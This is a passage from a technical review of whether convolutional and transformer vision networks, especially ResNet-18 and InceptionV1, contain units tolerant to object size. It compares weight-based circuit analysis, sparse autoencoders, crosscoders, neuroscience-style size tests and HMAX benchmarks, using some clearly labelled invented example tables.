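A match is good evidence only if we already know that T(a) detects an enlarged version of a's feature. Otherwise, any two units with similar weights could count as copies of each other. We can check what T(a) detects by tracing the connections back to the pixels, or by transforming images and measuring the responses. Olah and colleagues describe the second approach for rotation, which is to rotate images that activate one curve detector and see whether the other curve detectors respond in turn.

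### Circles and curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has a family of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. As a curve rotates, activity moves from one detector to the next. Olah and colleagues found similar families for hue, reflection and scale. Their main example for scale is the circle detector, which appears in a wide range of sizes. Detectors for small circles are usually in early layers, and those for large circles in later layers.

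The weights also repeat similar patterns at different sizes. Between the layers conv2d2 and mixed3a, small curve detectors combine into a small circle detector. Between mixed3b and mixed4a, large curve detectors combine into a large circle detector in the same general pattern. A related pattern produces "evolute" detectors, which respond to curves that face away from the centre. This pattern appears at a medium size between mixed3a and mixed3b, and at a large size between mixed3b and mixed4a.

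A match in the weights is more informative than two preferred images that look alike. A circle detector needs each arc in its proper place, so an accidental match across many orientations and positions would be surprising. But Olah and colleagues show the match only in diagrams of the weights. They do not measure it or compare it with the rate expected by chance. They also do not describe a resizing experiment for the circle detectors like the rotation experiment for curves.

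A chance rate would be useful because networks reuse simple spatial patterns at every depth. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"*, studied ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks whose spatial filters each process a single channel. Earlier work had sorted millions of these filters into a few shapes that recur across layers, mostly blurs and detectors of simple gradients. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned filters with eight idealised ones, and a reduced version of the network remained almost as accurate on ImageNet.

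Repeated filter shapes make scaled copies easier to produce, since the same filter covers more of the image in a deeper layer. They also make accidental matches more likely, because two filters can have the same shape while one takes input from curve detectors and the other from fur detectors. A convincing match therefore needs the right input features as well as the right spatial pattern.

Olah and colleagues also note that some families are missing copies, and that a unit may have slightly different connections from its relatives. They found the families by looking through units by hand. For some diagrams, including those of connections between early and late curve detectors, they deliberately chose units with clean weights. Such diagrams show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is.

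To check that they weren't imagining patterns in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by construction and the other half were invariant to rotation. They predicted that it would learn similar families if they had understood InceptionV1 correctly. It did learn similar detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parted fur, although its accuracy was very poor. This supports their account of rotation, but they didn't run an equivalent test for scale.

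*Curve Circuits* (2021) reports a more demanding check on what researchers read from weights. It describes a curve-detection algorithm found in InceptionV1's weights and a small network built by hand to implement that algorithm. The hand-built units responded much like InceptionV1's own curve detectors to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations. A similar reconstruction of a scale-invariant unit would be strong evidence that researchers had understood how the unit works.

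### How rotated and reflected copies become invariant units

Once a network has several copies of a feature, a later layer can combine them. Olah and colleagues give several examples. In one, some early units each detect a change from green to purple in one direction, and a later unit combines them around a circle to detect a green spot surrounded by purple. The weights rotate with the direction of each input, so the later unit responds in the same way however the spot is turned.

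The dog-head circuit does this for reflection. One group of units detects dog heads facing left and another detects those facing right. Both feed into a unit that responds to dog heads facing either way, and the weights from one group are a mirror image of the weights from the other. This is the equal-weight condition above, with T as a left-right flip.

The invariance in these examples is to rotation or reflection. Each circle detector combines curves of different orientations, so it is invariant to rotation, and the whole circuit repeats at different sizes. The article is therefore evidence for scaled copies, but it shows no scale-invariant unit that combines small and large circle detectors to detect circles of any size.

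### Adding copies from different depths

Rotated copies of a feature usually lie in the same layer, so the next layer can combine them directly. Scaled copies usually lie in different layers, and in a plain chain of layers each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Layer 6 could therefore combine a small circle from layer 3 with a large circle from layer 5 only if layers 4 and 5 passed the small-circle signal along.

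A skip connection carries the small copy forward without using any filters. The sum at the end of the block gives In and Pre a weight of 1 each, so it meets the equal-weight condition if they hold two copies of one feature. The two copies still need similar response strengths and must be in the same channel.

Networks without skip connections may also be able to combine copies of a feature at different sizes. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, but from mixed3a onwards its layers contain parallel branches with filters of different widths, which could produce small and large copies side by side. Longon suggests training a version of ResNet-18 without skip connections and looking for scaled copies within single layers. If they appeared there, the next layer could combine them in the ordinary way.

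### What the size of the weights shows

Longon's 2024 paper examines ResNet-18's weights for a different purpose, to explain why some channels mostly pass their input through while others overwrite it. For each channel in blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, Longon measured the average size of the weights in the block's second convolution and the size of the weight in the batch normalisation that follows. Both were significantly smaller in channels with a high mix ratio, which mostly pass their input through. The block seems to add little in these channels, so In reaches Post almost unchanged.

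The batch-normalisation weight is probably the better of the two measures. During training, batch normalisation divides each channel by the typical spread of its values, then multiplies by this weight. Doubling every convolution weight would also double the spread and leave the output about the same, so the size of the convolution weights alone doesn't determine how strongly Pre contributes.

The earlier evidence on inhibition was mixed, and Longon proposes looking at individual connections to settle the question. If a block erases the old feature by inhibition, the features with negative weights in its last convolution should resemble the features that produce In. The calculation has to include the sign of the batch-normalisation weight, because a negative weight reverses the effect of every connection before it.

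Weight size can help explain why a channel's mix ratio is high or low, but it doesn't show what In and Pre detect. A channel that adds cylinders to fur could have the same weight sizes as one that adds thin cylinders to thick ones.

### The missing check, for one channel

In both papers, Longon calls for a comparison like the one for InceptionV1's circles, arguing that scaled features in In and Pre "must also have correspondingly scaled circuitry". Neither paper includes one. Channel 178 of block 3.1 would be a good place to start, since it passed the selection criteria in both years and also passed with photographs.

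In for this channel comes from block 3.0 and Pre from block 3.1, and each block has 256 hidden channels between its two convolutions. The check could go as follows:

1. Read the weights of filter 178 in the second convolution of each block. Each filter has nine weights for each hidden channel. Multiply them by the multiplier of the batch normalisation that follows, so that their signs are correct.
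2. In each block, select the hidden channels that contribute most to filter 178 when the network processes photographs of cylinders.
3. Pair the hidden channels by size without looking at their weights to filter 178. For each one in block 3.0, enlarge its preferred image and find the hidden channel in block 3.1 that responds most strongly, relative to its usual range.
4. Compare the weights of each pair. If the lower edge of a thin cylinder excites In, the lower edge of a thick cylinder should excite Pre. Features that inhibit one should have enlarged versions that inhibit the other.
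5. Repeat the comparison between In of channel 178 and Pre of each of the other 255 channels.

The following invented numbers show two possible outcomes, with one total weight for each type of input:

| Input feature | Weight to In | Weight to Pre, if the circuits match | Weight to Pre, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper edge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Lower edge | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Line across the cylinder | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
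| Fur | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of weights agree, regardless of the weights' overall size. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated lists. Here it is 0.99 for the matching circuit and −0.31 for the other. The real value would need to be compared with those from step 5. If channel 178's own Pre ranked among the best 12 of all 256, a match that good would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Channels 29 and 113 also respond to slanted cylinders, so they might rank highly.

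Distances complicate step 4. In both blocks, the second convolution works on units 16 pixels apart and reaches one unit in each direction. If an edge is 16 pixels from the centre of a thin cylinder, the same edge on a cylinder twice as thick is 32 pixels from the centre, beyond that filter's reach. The first convolution has steps of 8 pixels in block 3.0 and 16 in block 3.1, so the two convolutions together reach 24 pixels from the centre in block 3.0 and 32 in block 3.1. That is only a third further, and the rest of a doubling would have to come from larger input features. Requiring identical three-by-three patterns would therefore reject some genuine copies. It would be better to compare the combined effect of both convolutions, measured in pixels.

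Block 3.0 also has its own skip connection, which adds another 128 weights to the calculation of In. These probably matter less because the block overwrites most of its channels.

Longon's "must" is also too strong. A network could recognise a thin cylinder by two edges close together and a thick one by the shading between its edges. In and Pre would then detect the same object at two sizes through different circuits. A good match would support Longon's interpretation of channel 178. A poor match would show that the two circuits aren't copies, but the responses could still be scale invariant.

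### Features that share channels

The comparison so far assumes that each channel represents one feature, but many channels respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. A single channel then contributes to several features.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover these features. It approximates the activations x at one position as

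x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the combination of channels that stands for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training favours solutions in which most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers, using two to eight times as many features as channels, and found curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered. A family that seems incomplete among the channels may therefore be complete among the features. The same could be true of families made up of one feature at several sizes.

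Gorton's example of channel 359 in mixed3b is directly relevant to Longon's channels. The channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors, plus a third feature that responded to both orientations. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the two ordinary ones strengthened. This suggests that the channel responds to both orientations because two features share it.

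Channel 178, which responds to thin and thick cylinders, could likewise contain two separate features. An autoencoder trained on Post in block 3.1 could help test this. A single feature that stayed active as a cylinder grew would support scale invariance, while separate features for thin and thick cylinders would suggest that the two features merely share the channel. The result might depend on the autoencoder's settings, as it did for the double curve, so the test would need several autoencoders.

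Superposition could also hide scale-invariant features from Longon's test. Fortunately, the residual sum works for combinations of channels as well as for single ones. For any combination d,

d · (In + Pre) = d · In + d · Pre.

Researchers could synthesise preferred images for d · In and d · Pre and apply the same criteria as before. This equation holds only for the values before the final ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each channel separately.

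Gorton tested the curve features on synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Changing a curve's radius is similar to changing its size, except that the line's thickness may stay the same. But Gorton's conclusions are about gaps in orientation, and Gorton doesn't report how large a change in radius each feature tolerates.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined the later layers mixed4a to mixed4e and found features for animals facing left and for animals facing right. Both feed into a feature for animal faces in the next layer, another example of tolerance to reflection. Bozoukov also found very similar features in neighbouring layers and suggests that the network copies them forward. If so, a network without skip connections can still carry features to later layers, which it would need to do to combine sizes from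 different depths.

### Group crosscoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder would represent a small circle and a large circle as two features, without showing that they are related. Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) introduces a method to look for such relationships during training.

The method starts with an image I and a set G of transformations. It records the activations for the original image, x₀, and joins the activations for all the transformed versions into one long list:

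x = [a(gI) for every g in G].

The crosscoder receives only x₀ and has to predict the whole of x:

f = ReLU(Wₑx₀ + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Training reduces both the error between x and x̂ and a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each learned feature has one block of numbers per transformation, which describes how the feature would appear in the layer's activations after that transformation. The layer represents the feature invariantly if all the blocks are the same; otherwise, the blocks show which combination of channels represents it after each transformation.

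To decide whether two features are copies, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one as if its image had been transformed, then calculates the cosine similarity between the result and the other feature. The pair's score is the highest similarity over all transformations.

Gorton used mixed3b and 32 transformations (16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a reflection). The features formed clusters that largely agreed with the families researchers had identified by hand. Curve detectors matched themselves only after a full turn, whereas a line detector matched after half a turn, as the shapes would. Gorton did not include scaling and mentions it only as a possible extension.

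Longon suggests adapting the method to look for scaled features in the residual stream. The adaptation would need more than a new list of transformations. Sixteen rotations of 22.5 degrees return an image to where it started, so the blocks can shift around in a circle. Repeated enlargement never returns an image to its original size, so with five sizes, a shift of two steps leaves only three blocks to compare. Enlargement also pushes parts of the image out of the frame, so fewer positions would have a counterpart at every size.

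The copies may also lie at different depths, but Gorton's crosscoder reads only one layer. For block 3.1, the list x could include both In and Pre at each of the five sizes, making 10 blocks of 256 numbers. Longon's hypothesis predicts features whose In blocks are strongest when the pattern is small and whose Pre blocks are strongest when it is large. The crosscoder would learn these features from photographs, and a feature wouldn't have to occupy a single channel.

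*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) describes an autoencoder that learns one set of features that stays the same when the image is transformed, while a separate matrix describes how the network's activations change. On images of simple shapes, such matrices explained more than 97 per cent of the variance that rotation caused in the activations of three kinds of network. Classifiers using the resulting features identified the shapes and their arrangement more accurately than classifiers using features from group crosscoders or ordinary sparse autoencoders. The images were transformed by quarter turns and flips. The method assumes that repeating a transformation eventually restores the original image, so it would need changes to handle scale.

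### Curve detectors and circuits in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and uses attention to exchange information between them. It has a residual stream like ResNet-18's, but a patch can receive information from the whole image in the first layer. So the argument that In should hold the smaller copy because of its narrower receptive field doesn't apply.

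*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes about 6,600 features from three vision transformers, found with sparse autoencoders and labelled by people. The second layer of one transformer contains curve detectors that are each tuned to a particular angle and together cover the full range of angles. One circuit builds them in much the same order as InceptionV1 does, combining colour contrasts into lines, lines into curves, and curves and lines into a more complex curve.

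The experiment used synthetic curves that varied in both angle and curvature, so it contained some information about size. But for each angle, the analysis kept only the highest response over all curvatures, so a detector that responded to every curvature could produce the same graph as one that responded to a single curvature. Plotting the same responses against curvature would show how much the detectors differ in the range of curvatures they respond to, without any new images.

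The same work found that strongly connected features in successive layers often use similar combinations of channels, a sign that the residual stream preserves them. Adding an early copy of a feature to a later one requires this preservation, but the study did not include a search for pairs of different sizes.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) studies scale invariance in another sense, where the whole input is multiplied by a constant. For an image, this would change the brightness of the pixels, not the size of an object. Normalisation removes the constant before each attention step, but the residual stream still carries it, so the balance between the stream and the newly computed values changes. The trained model compensated by making the new values larger. The finding that skip connections work against this kind of invariance doesn't contradict Longon's hypothesis,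 which concerns the size of features in an image.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the individual connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise a category. The researchers run the network on a photograph and on a copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. They then remove connections one at a time by substituting values from the altered copy, and keep those whose removal noticeably weakens the correct answer. The resulting circuits preserve most of the network's accuracy with a small fraction of its connections.

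Żukowska and colleagues compare the circuits for different categories and use them to counter misleading text in images, but they do not study object size. Their method could be applied to one category at two sizes. If recognising small and large dogs depended on separate connections in early layers and shared connections in later ones, the point where the two circuits met would be a good place to look for units that combine sizes.

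## Direct measurements of one unit's tolerance to size

Weights can show how a channel might respond to a feature at two sizes. A more direct test is to present one feature at many sizes and record each response. Longon's criteria do not include this test for Post. Neuroscientists have long run this test on single brain cells, and other researchers have adapted it to artificial networks.

### Size tests on single neurons

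In the standard experiment, a researcher records one neuron's activity while an animal looks at a screen. The researcher finds a shape that makes the neuron fire strongly, shows it at several sizes and plots the firing rate against size. A flat curve suggests tolerance, as long as the neuron fires much less for other shapes.

In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys* (1995), Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio recorded from 970 cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a region essential for recognising objects. The two monkeys they studied had learned to recognise computer-generated objects resembling bent wires or amoebas. Of the 970 cells, 61 responded more strongly to one or two views of a familiar object than to any of at least 60 similar objects, and some of these 61 kept responding when the object changed size.

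Tolerance varies widely between cells. In recordings from the front part of the same region, 21 per cent of cells responded over a size range of more than four octaves (sixteenfold), while 43 per cent responded over less than two (fourfold). By comparison, Longon's zoom covers one octave (twofold).

In *Contour Curvature As an Invariant Code for Objects in Visual Area V4* (2016), El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy studied V4, an earlier region that supplies much of the inferior temporal cortex's input. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular piece of an outline, such as a sharp tip at the top. When a shape doubles in size, the curvature of its tip halves. A neuron tuned to absolute curvature would therefore prefer a different shape at each size, while one tuned to curvature relative to the object's size would prefer the same shape at every size.

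To distinguish the two, they showed up to 13 shapes at eight rotations and, for most neurons, at four or five sizes, typically from 0.4 to 1.0 times the width of the neuron's receptive field. Enlarging a shape also moves its tip outwards, so they showed one size at matching positions to measure the effect of the movement alone. Relative curvature was the better fit for about 70 per cent of the 80 neurons they analysed.

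They summarised each neuron's preference at a given size by its tuning centroid, the average position in the series of shapes, weighted by response:

centroid = Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢ,

where xᵢ is the shape's number in the series and rᵢ is the response to it. They then fitted a line to the centroid against size, and a slope near zero means a stable preference. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells Reveals Shape Encoding* applies the same measurement to artificial cells in a model of V4 and reports slopes similar to those of the monkeys' neurons.

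A stable preference is not the same as a stable response. In this invented example, the shapes run from blunt (1) to sharp (5):

| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Centroid | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shapes | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Large shapes, neuron A | 4 | 12 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| Large shapes, neuron B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Neurons A and B respond identically to the small shapes. Neuron A still prefers shape 3 when the shapes are large, but it responds twice as strongly. El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy would count it as size invariant, because their definition allows the strength of the response to change. Neuron B has the same mean response at both sizes, but it prefers shape 4 when the shapes are large, and its response to shape 3 is 40 per cent lower.

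Longon's claim is about how the response to one feature changes as that feature grows, so testing it requires a third measurement, the response to shape 3 alone. This response rises from 10 to 20 in neuron A and falls from 10 to 6 in neuron B, so neither neuron is invariant in Longon's sense.

### A score that penalises insensitivity

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built the requirement for selectivity into a single number. A unit "fires" if its response exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires for 1 per cent of random inputs. The calculation then has three steps:

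1. Find the global firing rate G, the share of random inputs for which the unit fires. This is normally 0.01.
2. Take the inputs that activate the unit most, transform each by various amounts, and find the local firing rate L, the share of these versions for which the unit fires.
3. Divide: S = L / G.

With G at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. The following invented scores come from showing each unit its best image at nine sizes, including the original:

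| Unit | Fires at | L | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective and tolerant | 8 of 9 sizes | 0.89 | 0.01 | 89 |
| Selective but narrow | 3 of 9 sizes | 0.33 | 0.01 | 33 |
| Barely reacts to anything | the original, others by chance | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |
| Exactly constant | every size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The third unit might respond at 4.00 to most images and at 4.02 to its best one. A plot of its response against size would look flat, but resized copies of its best image are no more likely than other images to be among the 1 per cent that exceed its threshold. The fourth unit gives the same output for every image, so no threshold can make it fire for just 1 per cent of them, and dividing by G removes its apparent advantage.

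Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to shifts and rotations, not to size. They used striped patterns and videos, treating the frames just before and after a strongly activating frame as transformed versions of it. In a two-layer network with built-in pooling over position, the score for shifts in natural videos rose from 15.2 in the first layer to 23.0 in the second, and the score for objects rotating in depth rose from 10.7 to 19.3.

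The score would transfer easily to Longon's channels. Researchers could set Post's threshold using random validation photographs, then resize the photographs that activate Post most. They would need to divide by the firing rate for random photographs at the same size, because the side effects of enlargement could make a channel fire more often whatever the photograph shows.

The threshold also discards information about how much a response changes. With a threshold of 10, a response that falls from 30 to 11 still counts as firing, while one that falls from 10.5 to 9.5 does not. The score is therefore best read alongside the full curve of response against size.

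### How HMAX pools across sizes

Rodríguez and colleagues at Brown University applied the V4 experiment to ResNet-18. Their undated manuscript compares three widely used networks with a modern version of HMAX, a brain-inspired model that runs its filters over resized copies of each picture.

The copies let HMAX treat a smaller object much like a larger one. If an object shrinks by a factor of 1.19, the copy that is 1.19 times larger shows it at its original size, and the same filter detects it there. HMAX then combines the responses from neighbouring copies. An earlier paper from the same group, Pant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *HMAX Strikes Back*, keeps the larger of the two responses. The newer model replaces this choice with a weighted average in its intermediate stages:

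pooled response = Σ_σ α_σ F_σ, with α_σ = exp(s_σ) / Σ_τ exp(s_τ).

F_σ is the set of feature maps from the copy at size σ, and s_σ is a score that the network learns to calculate from those maps. If two copies have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The model pools over neighbouring sizes at two stages and takes the maximum over the remaining sizes near the end, so tolerance can build up gradually. A residual block uses a plain sum, which does not select between sizes.

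### The V4 test on four networks

Rodríguez and colleagues used the same class of contour shapes as El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy, at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 times full size. For each layer, they defined full size by the calculated receptive field of the central unit. They kept a unit if its strongest response was at least two standard deviations above its own average. They then found its preferred rotation, fitted a straight line to its mean response against size, and took the slope βᵢ. A layer's score is the median size of these slopes, ignoring their sign:

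score = medianᵢ |βᵢ|.

A lower score means greater invariance. HMAX's score comes from its second pooling stage, while each comparison network's score comes from its best layer, which gives those networks an advantage.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Score | Difference from V4 (χ²) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAX | 128.9 | 0.080 | 8.58 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 0.156 | 51.37 | < 0.001 |
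| AlexNet | 61.1 | 0.609 | 26.76 | 0.0004 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 0.754 | 31.82 | < 0.001 |

AlexNet is an early convolutional classifier, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. ResNet-18's score is more than nine times HMAX's, so by this measure a typical ResNet-18 unit is far less tolerant of size than a typical HMAX unit. This is the most direct evidence that ResNet-18's units are not generally tolerant of size.

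The last two columns compare each network's distribution of slopes with the published distribution for V4. ViT-B/16 has the second-lowest score but differs most from V4, which is possible because the score describes only the middle of the distribution. V4 also contains neurons whose preferences shift with size, so a layer of perfectly invariant units would not match it either.

HMAX's p-value of 0.21 means the test found no clear difference from V4, which doesn't show that the two match. With few units, a test can miss even a large difference, and the manuscript doesn't report how many units came from each network.

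The comparison may also involve two different quantities. Rodríguez and colleagues describe their measure in the main text as the stability of tuning preferences, which is what the V4 experiment measured, but their supplement defines it as the slope of the mean response. The supplement's definition would make neuron A in the earlier table look strongly dependent on size and neuron B perfectly invariant, while the centroid gives the opposite result for both.

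### What the slopes can miss

A straight line is a poor summary of a response that rises and then falls:

| Invented unit | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Nearly steady | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Nearly steady, ten times as strong | 9.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Barely reacting | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The peaked unit's response is four fifths below its maximum at either end of the range, but its score is perfect because the rise and the fall cancel. The nearly steady unit scores worse, even though its response changes by only about 17 per cent. Dividing the lowest response by the highest would give a better summary, 0.2 for the peaked unit and 0.86 for the nearly steady one.

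As the third row shows, a network whose activations are ten times as large also has slopes ten times as large, even when the proportional change is the same. Rodríguez and colleagues standardised the responses to decide which units to keep, but they don't specify in their definition of the slope whether it uses the standardised values. If it does, ResNet-18's score of 0.754 means that the typical unit's mean response changes by about 0.45 standard deviations between the smallest and largest shapes (0.754 × 0.6). If it uses raw activations, the scores of different networks aren't directly comparable.

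The rule for keeping units doesn't reliably exclude those that barely react, since it compares each unit's strongest response with its own usual variation. The full V4 set has 97 images at each of four sizes, or 388 in total. If a unit's responses to them were pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution, one or more would almost certainly be at least two standard deviations above the average. El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy used a stricter rule, keeping a neuron only if it fired at least four times as fast for some shape as with no shape on the screen.

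They also estimated most receptive fields from the neurons' actual responses, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues used the theoretical width. At the output of block 3.1 that width is 211 pixels, so the shapes would measure roughly 84 to 211 pixels. Luo and colleagues found that the region with real influence is much smaller. The outline of a large shape could therefore lie mostly where the unit hardly responds, and the response would change even if the unit tolerated a smaller range of sizes well. Silhouettes with one varying tip may also be poor stimuli for channels that respond to spotted textures or cylinders. Longon's use of each channel's own preferred image suits such channels better.

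### Accuracy, unfamiliar letters and brain recordings

Three further tests compare the same whole networks. In the first, Rodríguez and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs at seven sizes. HMAX's accuracy was stable at all seven, while the accuracy of the convolutional networks fell markedly when the photographs were not at their usual size.

The second test repeats an experiment in which people who didn't know Korean saw a Korean letter once and then judged whether a second letter, of a different size, was the same one. For each network, Rodríguez and colleagues correlated the activations for the two letters and counted the pair as matching if the correlation exceeded a threshold. The score was the share of same-letter pairs counted as matching minus the share of different-letter pairs. HMAX did about as well as people when the size changed, but the convolutional networks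 did much worse.

ResNet-18's best layer in this test was the first convolution of block 3.1, the block in which Longon found the most selected channels. Neighbouring units in that layer are 16 pixels apart, so the smallest letter (13 pixels) spans less than one step of the map and the largest (130 pixels) spans about eight. Because the correlation compares the two maps position by position and the larger letter activates units at more positions, the correlation can be low even if individual units tolerate the change in size.

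The third test measures how well a network's activations predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted the prediction using pictures at one size and tested it at sizes from about 0.75 to 1.35 times the original. HMAX's predictions stayed about as accurate across sizes, while those of the convolutional networks worsened, although both had done comparably well in the standard test.

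These results agree with the low V4 score for HMAX, but they don't show that pooling across sizes is the cause. Each comes from a single run, so some of the differences between networks could be due to chance in training. HMAX also has 11 times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and receives images 322 pixels wide instead of 224.

This difference in input size also makes the accuracy test uneven. At the largest size, the shorter side of the photograph is 454 pixels and each network receives only the centre. HMAX receives about half of the central square and the other networks about a quarter, so they have to recognise larger objects from less of the picture.

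Training is the most serious difference. Rodríguez and colleagues describe HMAX as trained without random changes of size, and its classification training did use a fixed size. But they added a second objective, which penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the same picture at neighbouring sizes:

L = L_classification + 0.1 L_consistency.

The pairs of sizes for the second term range from 0.49 to 2.0 times the normal size, which includes the accuracy test's full range of 0.50 to 1.41. HMAX was therefore trained directly to respond similarly at the tested sizes, and the V4 score measures something close to what this objective rewards. The comparison networks were trained on objects at various sizes through random cropping, but no objective required their internal responses to match across sizes.

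The resized copies alone probably don't account for the stable accuracy. The four copies range from 0.708 to 1.189 times the normal size, so an object shrunk to half its size appears in them at 0.35 to 0.59 times its usual size. These sizes are all smaller than any the network receives from the normal picture. The rest of the stability must come from the second objective or from the variety of object sizes in ordinary photographs.

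Pant and colleagues provide some evidence that pooling helps by itself. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them at other sizes. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, did well within their training range but much worse outside it, even after training on a fourfold range of sizes. The original HMAX, which lacks the consistency objective, did better at new sizes. But digits are far simpler than photographs, and the original HMAX used filters of 16 sizes.

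A cleaner comparison would train HMAX and ResNet-18 with and without the consistency objective, using similar numbers of parameters and several random starts for each. If ResNet-18 trained with the objective were as tolerant to size as HMAX, explicit pooling would not be necessary for that tolerance.

### How a median can hide a tolerant minority

The Brown result is compatible with Longon's finding that 18 per cent of channels in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 passed the selection criteria, because a minority of channels can differ greatly from the rest without changing the median. If 46 of the 256 channels in block 3.1 had a slope of 0.05 and the other 210 had a slope of 0.80, the median would be 0.80, the same as if every channel had that slope.

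Goodfellow and colleagues anticipated this problem. A network might use one group of units to represent an object's position, another its orientation and another its identity. Each group would have to vary with some transformation, so averaging over all units would lower the score of a network that divided the work efficiently. When they compared networks of different depths, they averaged only the top-scoring fifth of units. In the invented layer, the most tolerant fifth has an average slope of 0.12, which shows that there is a tolerant minority not visible in the median.

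The two results are therefore compatible. The Brown score suggests that tolerance to size is not typical of ResNet-18's units, but it does not show whether Longon's selected channels have it. Rodríguez and colleagues list receptive fields for the outputs of stages 2 and 3, which are Post in blocks 2.1 and 3.1. A unit-by-unit analysis could compare the slopes of Longon's 46 channels in block 3.1 with those of the other 210, without new images. If the selected channels' responses were no flatter than the others', that would count against the selection criteria, at least for features similar to the test shapes.

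### Searching for varied images with the same response

The tests so far require researchers to choose the transformation in advance. The diverse synthesis of Cadena and colleagues instead searches for whatever variation a unit tolerates. It adjusts all the images in a batch together to increase

L = Σᵢ yᵢ + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ minᵢ,ⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ, and P(xᵢ) measures how much the image resembles a natural one. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by their activations in the preceding layer. Increasing λ forces the images further apart. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues use the largest λ at which the average response stays above 90 per cent of its maximum.

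They use the smallest distance because the average can be misleading. For a unit that responds to stripes wherever the light and dark bands fall, maximising the average distance could put half the images at one position of the bands and half at the opposite one, with none in between. Maximising the smallest distance spreads the images evenly.

The method was tested on a simulated brain cell that responded at more than 80 per cent of its maximum for every position of the bands. Four of six ordinary synthesis runs, each from a different random start, produced an image with the bands in the single best position. Repeating Longon's synthesis would have the same limitation, since similar images from every run wouldn't show that the channel responds strongly only to images like them.

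In one layer of VGG-19, every unit's preferred images could vary at least twice as much, by this distance measure, as those from ordinary synthesis, with no more than a 10 per cent loss of response. Units in an untrained copy of the network tolerated much less variation, so most of the tolerance came from training. The kind of tolerance differed between units. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and orientation, but its response depended on the spacing of the lines. Another responded to a circular shape in a fixed place, and its images included variations that could be combined into circles of several sizes and colours.

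The second unit is a good example of partial tolerance to size in a convolutional network without skip connections. It provides more specific evidence than a layer's median, but Cadena and colleagues identified the tolerance from the images and didn't plot the unit's response against size.

They found that units in the early layers of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, allowed less variety on average than those in VGG-19, and hardly any tolerated shifts of a repeating pattern. Many still tolerated local distortions of a shape, the type of tolerance that included size in VGG-19, so the result doesn't show that residual networks lack tolerance to size. ResNet-50 and VGG-19 also differ in depth and other design details, so skip connections may not explain the difference.

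Sensitivity to a pattern's position complicates tests that only resize an image. Suppose that a texture has dark bands 20 pixels apart and the test enlarges it by 10 per cent about the centre. A band 100 pixels from the centre moves to 110, where a light band used to be. A position-sensitive unit could lose much of its response there even if it would tolerate bands 22 pixels apart. This effect might influence the results for Longon's spotted-texture channel. Testing several shifts of the pattern at each size, and keeping the highest response, would separate tolerance to size from tolerance to position.

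Diverse synthesis can also miss tolerance to size. A batch contains only six images, which may differ in colour or texture if those changes increase the distance more than a change of size would. The 90 per cent threshold is stricter than Longon's ratio criterion, so if a channel keeps 75 per cent of its response to an enlarged feature, synthesis might never produce the enlarged version. Several sizes in a batch would support scale invariance, but a single size would be weak evidence against it.

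### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search much further from the preferred image. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with a reference image that strongly activates a unit and looks for new images that meet two goals:

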